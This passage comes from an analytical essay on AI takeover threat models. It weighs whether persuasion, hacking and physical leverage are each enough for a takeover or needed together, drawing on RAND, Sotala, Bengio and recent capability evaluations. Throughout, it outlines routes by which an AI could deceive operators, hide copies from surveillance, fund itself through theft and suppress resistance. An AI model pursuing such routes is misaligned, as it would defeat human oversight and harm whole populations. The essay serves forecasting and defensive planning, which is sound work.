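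In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems reason like this and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The first AI to attack might use whichever capability had matured by then, perhaps years before any AI could win. The capability it used would therefore be weak evidence of which takeover route becomes feasible first.

### Mass death and control

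Meeting Sotala's lower standard would not give an AI control. An engineered pandemic could kill far more than ten million people and still leave survivors who could find the AI's computers and shut them down. It might also kill the people who kept those computers supplied with electricity and spare parts. To gain control, the AI would also need a way to replace those workers and stop the survivors from fighting back.

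Hacking has a similar limitation. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* argues that even the most damaging cyberattacks on whole societies wouldn't come close to causing extinction, and that the greater concern is that hackers could get access to bioweapons, nuclear arsenals or autonomous weapons. The article is about people misusing AI, and extinction is a different outcome from takeover, but in both cases much of the danger of hacking seems to come from what else it could give access to.

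Only one of the four example scenarios in Sotala's summary of the chapter has an AI use crucial capabilities to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In that scenario, Google starts making business decisions on the advice of a strategy AI. The advice makes the company richer and more influential, and the AI nudges it into increasingly questionable ways of gaining power. Meanwhile, code that the AI has written secretly sabotages other people's AI projects, until Google dominates the world with the AI effectively in charge. The AI does take over, but it is good at strategy, persuasion and sabotage, and it starts with the resources of one of the world's largest companies.

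### What a chain of conversions requires

The hacker's route to a weapon needs more than intrusion. The AI has to plan several years ahead, and it needs some persuasion, because somebody has to sign the front company's contracts and the scientists have to believe its cover story. It also has to avoid discovery throughout, because a bank that notices the theft can alert the police, who can close the company. The route may begin with any one of intrusion, persuasion or technology research, but it then requires all three of planning, secrecy and enough time.

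These extra requirements can change which capability determines when a takeover becomes feasible. In the earlier example, intrusion arrived in year 1 and took four years to convert into physical leverage, so the takeover became feasible in year 5. If the conversion also needs persuasion, which arrives in year 3, the takeover becomes feasible in year 7. Delaying persuasion by a year would then delay the takeover, but delaying intrusion by a year would not. Someone who had overlooked the front company would have wrongly focused on intrusion.

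Secrecy is hard to maintain over many steps. If an AI has an 80% chance of escaping notice at each of the five steps, and the chances are independent, it has about a 33% chance of getting through all of them unnoticed.

Critics have complained that takeover stories leave out this sort of detail. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* calls much of the discussion among effective altruists highly superficial and says it ignores many practical obstacles. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds few concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to posing a catastrophic threat.

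Bostrom answers that the details of any particular story don't matter. A superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could, so the scenarios people invent set only a lower bound on what it could do. This argument is reasonable for a superintelligence, but much less convincing for an AI with one superb skill and otherwise ordinary abilities, because it might be no better than we are at thinking of plans.

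### The argument from many routes

There may be many routes, even if each one is difficult. Sotala argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that people who want to keep AI under control must deal with every pathway to disaster. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of being workable, the chance that at least one was workable would be about 40%.

That figure depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose instead that all ten routes require the AI to stay hidden for years, which has a 10% chance of being possible, and that each route also has a separate obstacle, which the AI has a 50% chance of being able to overcome. Each route still has a 5% chance of being workable, but the chance that at least one is workable is just under 10%. Adding more routes of the same kind would barely raise it.

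Sotala's examples are far from independent, and Sotala says they can happen together and reinforce one another. One is a "hardware overhang", in which computing power has become so plentiful that thousands or millions of AIs can run as soon as the first good algorithm for general intelligence is found. In the others, AIs design ever faster hardware for themselves, design ever more intelligent successors, or gradually take over work from humans until they run large parts of society. These are all ways for AI to become more powerful in general, so they don't show that persuasion, intrusion and biological warfare are each enough for a takeover.

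Alternatives can also help an AI within a single route. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a scenario where hundreds of millions of AIs, each about as capable as a skilled human, look for somewhere to operate safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, trick the company that runs them into thinking they are hard at work, or use military drones they control to defend some territory. Suppose a plan has three steps, and each method for completing a step has an independent 50% chance of working. With one method per step, the plan succeeds 12.5% of the time. With three methods per step, and time to try them all, it succeeds about 67% of the time.

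An AI may not have time to try every route, because a failed attempt may alert people and lead them to block the remaining ones. In the example of ten independent routes, an AI that could try only one, and couldn't tell in advance which would work, would have a 5% chance of success instead of the 40% it would have if it could try all ten. The existence of many routes is therefore a better reason for defenders to guard against all of them than to expect any particular attempt to succeed.

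### What can be ranked

If one strong capability is enough, the routes can be ranked by when an AI could finish turning each capability into control. This depends on both when the capability arrives and how long the conversion takes. Suppose intrusion reaches a dangerous level in year 1 and takes six years to convert into control, while persuasion reaches a dangerous level in year 3 and takes two. The persuasion route would be complete in year 5 and the intrusion route in year 7, even though the intrusion capability arrived first. Better bank security could delay the intrusion route further, even if AI's hacking ability stayed the same.

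A shared requirement could make it irrelevant whether AI mastered persuasion or intrusion first. If neither conversion could begin until AI could plan over several years, and that ability arrived in year 9, the persuasion route would be complete in year 11 and the intrusion route in year 15. Persuasion would still come first, but only because its conversion was faster.

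## The view that takeover needs several capabilities at once

People who think a takeover needs several capabilities at once expect its timing to depend on whichever is hardest for AI to gain. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has made a detailed argument of this kind, but about human extinction. Critics have replied that an AI could take over without killing everyone.

### RAND's three extinction scenarios

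In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer describes their method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

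The RAND team started with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI could launch all of nine countries' 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of the systems. The team found no plausible way that any of these would cause extinction.

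The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. They thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens close to 100% lethal, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. But even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off, and by then the people who kept its computers running would be dying too. The team could not rule out human extinction by this route, but could not tell whether it was likely.

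The third scenario was deliberate overheating of the planet. Extra carbon dioxide would not be enough, but factories can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might falsify their hypothesis, although they were unsure how AI would help cause it.

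Vermeer describes all of these plans as immensely challenging and says that none of them could happen by accident. An attacker might also combine them. According to the report, a pathogen might not have to stay more than 99% lethal if somebody also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. The weapons can therefore partly substitute for one another.

### Four requirements

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

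- The objective of causing extinction.
- Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing.
- The ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

According to Scientific American, an AI's attempt would fail if it lacked any one of these four capabilities. Vermeer still finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

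An objective is not a capability, since an AI could be able to kill everyone without aiming to. The other three requirements are capabilities. One is persuasion, and the other two, control of physical systems and survival without maintainers, are both forms of physical leverage. Intrusion is not a separate requirement, but it is one way to gain control of a physical system such as a chemical plant.

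### What follows if all of them are necessary

Suppose persuasion arrives in year 2, control of physical systems in year 5 and survival without maintainers in year 15. By the min-max rule, a plan that needs all three on the day it begins becomes feasible in year 15.

Early success in one capability can therefore be weak evidence that danger is near. If each of the three capabilities is equally likely to arrive in any year from 1 to 10, independently of the others, a plan that needs all three becomes feasible in about year 8 on average. If persuasion then arrives in year 1, the average moves only to about year 7. If any one capability were enough, the plan would already be feasible in year 1.

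The news about persuasion still doubles the chance that the plan will be feasible by year 5, from one in eight to one in four. But if survival without maintainers could not become feasible before year 11, the news would not change the forecast.

A strict list of requirements would also help defenders, because they would only have to deny the AI one of them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They discuss a RAND report on protecting critical infrastructure from such a system. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that protecting infrastructure would stop an AI when it tries to do harm, rather than trying to confine it from the start. If this worked, it would also protect against an obedient AI in the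 hands of a rogue state or a power-hungry company. Such a defence is most valuable if every takeover route depends on what it protects.

### Capabilities in combination

The *International AI Safety Report* deals with an outcome much closer to takeover. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. They list seven relevant capabilities an AI could have: acting autonomously towards goals, deceiving, working out what others believe and intend, understanding its own situation, evading oversight, persuading, and making copies of itself that can survive in different circumstances. An AI would have to use several of these together and in sequence, over long periods and in the real world.

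An AI might need several capabilities at once to take over. For example, an AI that could copy itself to new computers but couldn't tell when it was under surveillance might reveal where every copy was. If it could detect the surveillance but couldn't evade it, it would have to stay where it was.

But Bengio and colleagues also write that experts do not agree on exactly which combination of capabilities, or what level of each, takeover would require. Their list is a selection of relevant capabilities, not a set of necessary ones. Their assessment supports the idea that takeover capabilities are complements, but forecasters cannot tell from it which capability will be the bottleneck.

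They add that capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand well, which makes it hard to say when an AI has crossed a danger threshold. If so, forecasters would have to predict the capabilities jointly, as in the earlier example of persuasion and intrusion.

A capability with a single name can require several separate abilities. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model copied what it treated as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it learned) to new servers. But models at the time could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, so a high score for copying files would have been a poor guide to whether they could spread in the real world.

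In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not integrate their capabilities well enough to cause loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which fell far short of lasting control but combined several abilities in sequence outside the laboratory.

The way people deploy AI can also supply a missing requirement. Bengio and colleagues say that the risk depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI has access to, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to copy itself than an AI that manages cloud computers. RAND suggests that if millions of robots are in use, a software update might be enough to make them serve a hostile AI. RAND has also written a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. In a world like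 that, an AI could gain physical leverage without becoming more intelligent, once people had bought and connected enough robots.

### Doubts about one step and doubts about the whole plan

Some sceptics of AI takeover doubt individual steps in the story. One singles out the claims that AI would greatly speed up science, quickly build new weapons, and manipulate large numbers of people.

The critic observes that the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but neither scientific nor economic progress has clearly accelerated. Adding millions of AI researchers might therefore achieve less than people expect. This argument is stronger for research that depends on laboratories and factories than for research an AI can do entirely on a computer.

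The doubts about weapons concern time and secrecy. Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI making an entirely new weapon would need special equipment, raw materials and repeated tests, all of which would be hard to hide.

Leaders such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers partly through personal presence and victories, which an AI trying to manipulate people by text would lack. It could use a human figurehead, but would then depend on that person's loyalty. It could pay people, but governments can freeze its money. If it seized territory to protect itself, it would face blockades and sanctions.

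Each of these points makes a particular plan less likely or slower, but none alone shows that takeover needs several capabilities. Even if new weapons take twenty years to develop, an AI that can seize existing ones doesn't have to wait. To cast doubt on takeover itself, the critic would have to show that every workable plan includes the doubtful step.

The critic does make one argument about how the steps depend on each other. To speed up science substantially, an AI might have to reshape societies and economies, which would already require extensive control over human affairs. If an AI needs new technology to gain control, and control to develop the technology, then neither is enough without the other, which is a reason to think they are complements.

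This circular dependence is weaker if an AI can have partial control. An AI that helped run a successful company might direct a modest amount of research, which would make the company richer and give the AI more research to direct. The argument then implies that takeover would be slow rather than impossible, and people would have more chances to notice it.

In reply to the critic, a commenter argued that intelligence can partly replace experiments. Someone who knows a video game extremely well can finish it far faster than an ordinary good player, even without exploiting its bugs. If many technologies would give an AI a large advantage, it needs only one that it could develop with few experiments. This is plausible, but the comparison with games doesn't show how much laboratory work an AI could skip.

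### Taking control without killing everyone

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints. Extinction is unusually hard to cause because, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

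The Existential Risk Observatory is one of the two groups behind TakeOverBench. Its main objection to RAND, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, is that whoever takes power by force seldom kills everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI would likewise only have to show enough strength, and disable enough of its opponents, to make resistance seem pointless.

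Germany's conquest of the Netherlands shows that a conqueror may need to kill very few people, but it doesn't show that a few capabilities are enough. Germany already had an army inside the country and could make a believable threat, carry it out, and occupy the country afterwards. Allied forces ended the occupation in 1945, whereas an AI would need control that nobody could ever reverse.

The Observatory also suggests that an AI might manipulate the media to keep people from resisting, and steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges to hire anyone it needed. This plan is easier than killing everyone, but it still combines persuasion, intrusion and physical leverage.

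The table compares what RAND's four requirements would mean for extinction and for a takeover that leaves people alive.

| Requirement | To kill everyone | To gain lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Extinction | Control, for whatever purpose |
| Physical systems | Enough to reach every surviving community | Enough to defeat or deter resistance |
| Persuasion or deception | Help and secrecy until nobody can stop the attack | The same, and then continued obedience |
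| Survival without maintainers | Needed once the maintainers are dead | Not needed while people keep the machines running |

The Observatory is right that RAND's list does not apply unchanged to takeover, because the AI could leave remote villages alone and people could go on running its power stations. But preventing resistance would be harder than in an extinction scenario, since an AI that keeps billions of people alive has to stop them from organising against it for as long as it rules. The comparison makes takeover look easier than extinction, but it does not show that a single capability would be enough.

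### Needing a capability at the start or later

An AI that had taken control would have plenty of time to do anything else it wanted. The Observatory argues that extinction could then follow by any means and over any timespan. In the discussion below the reply, a defender of this view adds that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext.

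This matters for dates because an AI may need some capabilities when it begins and others only later. In the earlier example, persuasion arrived in year 2, control of physical systems in year 5 and survival without maintainers in year 15. Suppose the AI can seize power with persuasion and physical control, and then hold it for H years while people still maintain its machines. The earliest year in which it could safely begin is

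start = max(5, 15 − H)

If the AI can hold power for 10 years or more, it can begin in year 5. If it can hold power for only four years, it has to wait until year 11. If it can't hold power for any length of time, it has to wait until year 15, just as if it needed every capability at once.

In a fast pandemic, H is close to zero because the attack kills the people who keep the AI running. That explains why the RAND team treated the ability to survive without human maintainers as something the AI must already have. An AI that rules over living people has a larger H, and might also shorten the wait by ordering them to build robots. If that moved the date from year 15 to year 9, the AI could begin its takeover in year 5 even if it could hold power for only four years.

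Once the AI can hold on until it no longer needs people, humans can no longer reverse the takeover, even though the AI still depends on them for maintenance. In the example with H at 10, this happens in year 5. Control of physical systems then determines when takeover becomes possible, while survival without maintainers may still determine when extinction becomes possible. A forecaster who used RAND's requirements to date a takeover could place it ten years too late.

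Control may also remove some of RAND's other requirements. The team argued that nobody could overheat the planet unintentionally, because producing enough greenhouse gas to do so would require hiding the production from human observers. An AI that already ruled would not need to hide it, so it could make the gases openly, or heat the planet as a side effect of its own industry without aiming at extinction.

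This reply refutes the claim that an AI must meet all four requirements before it starts. But the AI would still need several capabilities at the start, when people can still fight back. Holding power while depending on people is also dangerous for the AI, since the staff of a power station can cut off its electricity. An AI that overestimated H might seize power and then lose it.

### Alternatives and correlation

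A long list of requirements can make takeover look less likely than it is. If an AI has to meet four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, its chance of meeting all of them is about 6%. An analyst who split the plan into more steps and still gave each one a 50% chance would get an even lower figure. But smaller steps are usually easier, so each should have a higher chance.

The calculation also goes wrong if it includes only one way of meeting each condition. RAND's pathogen scenario requires either human assistance or generally capable robots. If human helpers became available in year 3 and suitable robots in year 12, the AI could meet that condition in year 3, but an analyst who considered only robots would put the date nine years too late.

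There may be takeover plans that nobody has considered. The Observatory complains that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and overheating the planet. One commenter defended RAND's narrow scope and asked critics to offer a concrete alternative. That is a fair request of anyone who claims to have found an easier method. It does less to support RAND's conclusion that an AI lacking any of the four requirements would fail, because that conclusion covers every possible plan and the team examined only three.

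Correlation can matter even more. Suppose each of four conditions has a 50% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all four is about 6%. If each condition after the first instead has an 80% chance once the AI has met the ones before it, the chance of meeting all four is about 26%. If the four always hold or fail together, it is 50%. Conditions met in sequence are especially likely to be correlated, because an AI that has succeeded so far has more money, computers and helpers for the next step.

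These objections defeat the argument that takeover is almost impossible because a long list of guessed probabilities multiplies to a tiny number. They do not defeat the RAND team's argument, because the team was sceptical of probability forecasts and did not rely on one. Nor do they show that capabilities are substitutes. Even if four requirements are very likely to be met together, an AI that meets three still has to wait for the fourth. Correlation is also likely to be stronger for some pairs of capabilities than for others. An AI that gets better at planning may well get better at deception too, but the robots it needs would still have to be built.

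## The view that general ability makes the order unimportant

AI companies train general models rather than separate systems for hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and an improvement to a general model tends to raise many of its abilities at once. Some people therefore expect persuasion, intrusion and physical leverage to become dangerous at about the same time. AI might also automate AI research, and then quickly train new models in whatever the old ones lacked. If the capabilities arrive close enough together, knowing which came first has no practical use.

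### How short the gap has to be

An order can exist and still be useless. Suppose a takeover needs all three capabilities, and people treat the arrival of the first as a warning. The warning helps only if they notice it and finish responding before the last capability arrives. So the order matters if

gap between arrivals > time to notice + time to respond

Suppose intrusion becomes feasible first, evaluators take three months to notice, and governments then take nine months to secure the systems that a takeover would depend on. If the last capability needed for a takeover arrives 30 months after intrusion, governments finish 18 months before it arrives. If it arrives only six months after intrusion, a takeover becomes feasible six months before they finish.

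If any one capability is enough, a takeover is already feasible when the first one arrives, so its arrival comes too late to be a warning. Knowing the order in advance would tell defenders which route to block first, but blocking it would delay a takeover only until the next route opens. For example, if hacking became feasible six months before any other route, a perfect defence against it would delay a takeover by only six months.

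A forecast of when the capabilities will arrive would still be useful, since defenders could start work before the first one arrives. But if they all arrive within a short time, knowing the order adds little, because every defence has to be ready at about the same time.

The time needed to respond also varies. Defenders can use AI too, as Hugging Face did when it reconstructed the July break-in within hours. But passing a law or replacing a power station's equipment takes longer, however good the AI is.

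### Whether capabilities rise together

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and "pretraining loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a single number, a model's loss, largely describes a wide range of its abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively step by step. Once the loss fell below 0.8, OpenAI's models gained what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in fields including cybersecurity and mathematics. So at least two quite different skills became much stronger during the same period of general progress.

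Progress on different measures of AI capability has also sped up together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by models that reason before they answer. This suggests a shared cause, though the measures may also overlap in what they test.

But abilities that rise together can still become dangerous at different times. Suppose intrusion and persuasion each rise by one level a year, so that they are perfectly correlated. Intrusion starts at level 4 and becomes dangerous at level 5. Persuasion starts at level 2 and becomes dangerous at level 8. Intrusion becomes dangerous in year 1 and persuasion in year 6, because persuasion has further to go, and the correlation doesn't measure that distance.

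Pretraining loss doesn't show which capabilities will come next either. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance that cybersecurity and mathematics would take off at the levels of loss where they did. He expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

Faster progress brings the arrivals closer together. If both capabilities in the example rose by four levels a year, intrusion would arrive after three months and persuasion after 18, so the gap would shrink from five years to 15 months. The case for near-simultaneous arrival therefore depends more on how fast AI improves than on how closely its abilities are correlated.

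Pretraining loss also leaves out a good deal. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

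| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi writes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training.

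Developers choose which tasks a model practises in reinforcement learning, which weakens the argument from general ability. A company that sells a coding assistant will have it practise coding, and some of what it learns will help it to hack. It may learn much less about winning over a hostile politician. A combined score could rise steadily while the gap between those two abilities widened.

### AI that does AI research

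An AI that could do AI research might close such gaps on purpose. To make a model more persuasive, for example, researchers would collect examples, design practice tasks, train a new version, test it and repeat. People can already do this, but AI might do it much faster. Bostrom relies on the same process when he argues that an AI that excels at improving AI could give itself every other superpower.

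*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of the process, deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It gave 20 models eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding AI, the same one throughout, wrote and ran the programs, so that a model could not score higher by being a better programmer. The limit was 40 hours on one specialised processor. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding AI under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard.

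Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the human standard, so it could typically reach the same score in less than half the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration. Regardless of how much computing time the models used, their scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period. AI has become much faster at matching expert results, while the best results it can eventually reach have kept improving at the old pace. The extra speed could bring a missing capability much sooner if people already know how to train it, but TasteVal gives less reason to expect it soon if training it requires a discovery that has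 eluded the experts.

Jaffe and Sherburn also designed their problems to be easy to check and to give quick feedback, which they acknowledge may overstate progress. Hacking shares these features, because an AI can find out within seconds whether it has broken into a test computer, whereas it takes a year to find out whether someone will stay loyal for a year.

METR got a weaker result with older models in July 2026. Volunteers in a public contest had cut the training time of a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models a version of the training process that people had already improved 78 times, and let each model spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 sped it up by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two other models made no real progress. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spent roughly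 $2,500 of working time on each 1%. AI was better value only on budgets below a limit that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

The models in TasteVal were newer, but they also had more left to find. METR (2026) warns that AI may solve textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly tuned methods that leading companies use. It also cites two reports in which researchers estimated that AI had made them about two or four times as productive, and notes that both urge great caution about these figures.

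### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

METR also investigated Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that using AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

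The forum user nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If AI research assistants had caused the second speedup, one might expect the industry's leading edge to have sped up twice, to four times its original pace, but each company sped up only once. A more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic may have made the same change to its training a year after OpenAI.

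OpenAI's pretraining loss raises the same problem of interpretation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the company's figures for 13 models to calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. A commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once.

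If AI research assistants are the cause, each generation could speed up the next, and the gaps between capabilities could keep shrinking. If the companies were catching up on delayed work, the gaps will stop shrinking after a while. OpenAI's own account supports the second explanation for most of what happened in 2026, but Pachocki thinks AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

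### Jaggedness

AI's abilities are less even than the word "general" suggests. A model might outperform most experts at mathematics but fail a puzzle that an ordinary adult finds easy. Researchers call this "jaggedness". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind preprint, proposes a way to measure it.

The first step is to choose a list of tasks. These could be mental abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the jobs for which people actually use AI. For each task, the method compares the model's score with human scores:

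z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z of 2 means the model scores two standard deviations above the human average, where the standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. Morris and colleagues suggest treating any z score above 3 as 3 and any below −3 as −3, so that extreme scores don't dominate. The list of z scores is the model's "jaggedness profile". The standard deviation of those z scores is its "jaggedness index", which is zero if the model has the same z score on everything.

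Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks and two generations of Google's Gemini model.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and its performance is more even because it improved most on the task where it had been weaker. If persuasion, intrusion and physical leverage followed the same pattern, they would tend to become feasible closer together in time. But two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration.

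The index could also hide the gap that matters for takeover. Suppose an AI is 10 standard deviations above human experts at hacking and 3 above them at persuasion. The cap counts both as 3, so the index is zero, which means perfectly even. If a takeover required persuasion at 5, the AI would still fall short there, even if its hacking was good enough. The index also depends on the choice of tasks, so leaving out physical work could make a model look more even than it is.

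Morris and colleagues write that experiments suggest jaggedness is a structural property of current AI, so more scale alone may not remove it. They speculate that more pretraining might make models smoother and that reinforcement learning might make them more jagged. If they are right, OpenAI's rapid progress in pretraining in 2026 would be a reason to expect the gaps in models' abilities to narrow.

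Coey's *On Jaggedness* (2026), by contrast, claims that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing. Coey offers no measurements, but argues that if AI is very jagged, then by the time it matches people at its worst task, it will be far beyond them at most others. A takeover that required AI's weakest capability would therefore involve an AI that was formidable at most other things. Defences designed to stop AI hacking in year 1 might be useless against AI hacking in year 8.

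### Hacking in late 2026

The most striking recent measurements are of AI models' ability to break into computer networks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate way in for the AI to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the section that held the company's research.

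GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to breach a simulated network, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault interrupted its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI released all three between July and November. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features, nobody was watching for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. An AI attempting a takeover would have to do both, probably many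 times.

Zero Energy also gives some idea of how long people need to notice a new capability. AISI spent five months building the network, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying "It was solved the first time we used it". Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. AISI now warns that AI could become able to solve new test networks before their builders finish them. If evaluators need five months to build a test and AI goes from always failing to always succeeding in about four, a second capability could arrive before they have measured the first.

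Even within hacking, AI ability is uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a test in which AI looks for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so what people find difficult only partly predicted what the AI would find difficult. Whether AI can already hack well enough for a takeover depends on which of these challenges the takeover would resemble.

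### Comparing hacking with persuasion

Nobody can tell whether hacking is ahead of persuasion unless both are measured on a common scale, and evaluators rarely use one even for skills that are easier to compare. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of AISI's tests. By 2025, AI could complete about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks and over 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour, and it outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge. These results don't show which skill was furthest ahead, because the tests didn't measure the skills on a common scale.

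Persuasion and robotics would each be measured in different units. A persuasion trial might measure how many points people's opinions move after a conversation, and a robotics test might count how many objects a robot packs correctly in an hour. An AI that moves opinions by 10 points can't be ranked against one that breaks into a network for $168.

The jaggedness profile puts scores on a common scale by comparing each with human performance, but equal scores are not necessarily equally important. Being two standard deviations better than experts might be enough for one step of a takeover and far from enough for another.

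The comparison works if both capabilities are used to reach the same outcome. Suppose an AI needs access to the control room of a power station. In realistic trials, hacking gets it in 60% of the time and persuading an employee 20% of the time, so hacking is ahead. Now suppose it needs a minister's signature on an order. Forging the order by hacking works 5% of the time and persuading the minister works 15% of the time, so persuasion is ahead, even though the AI's skills have not changed.

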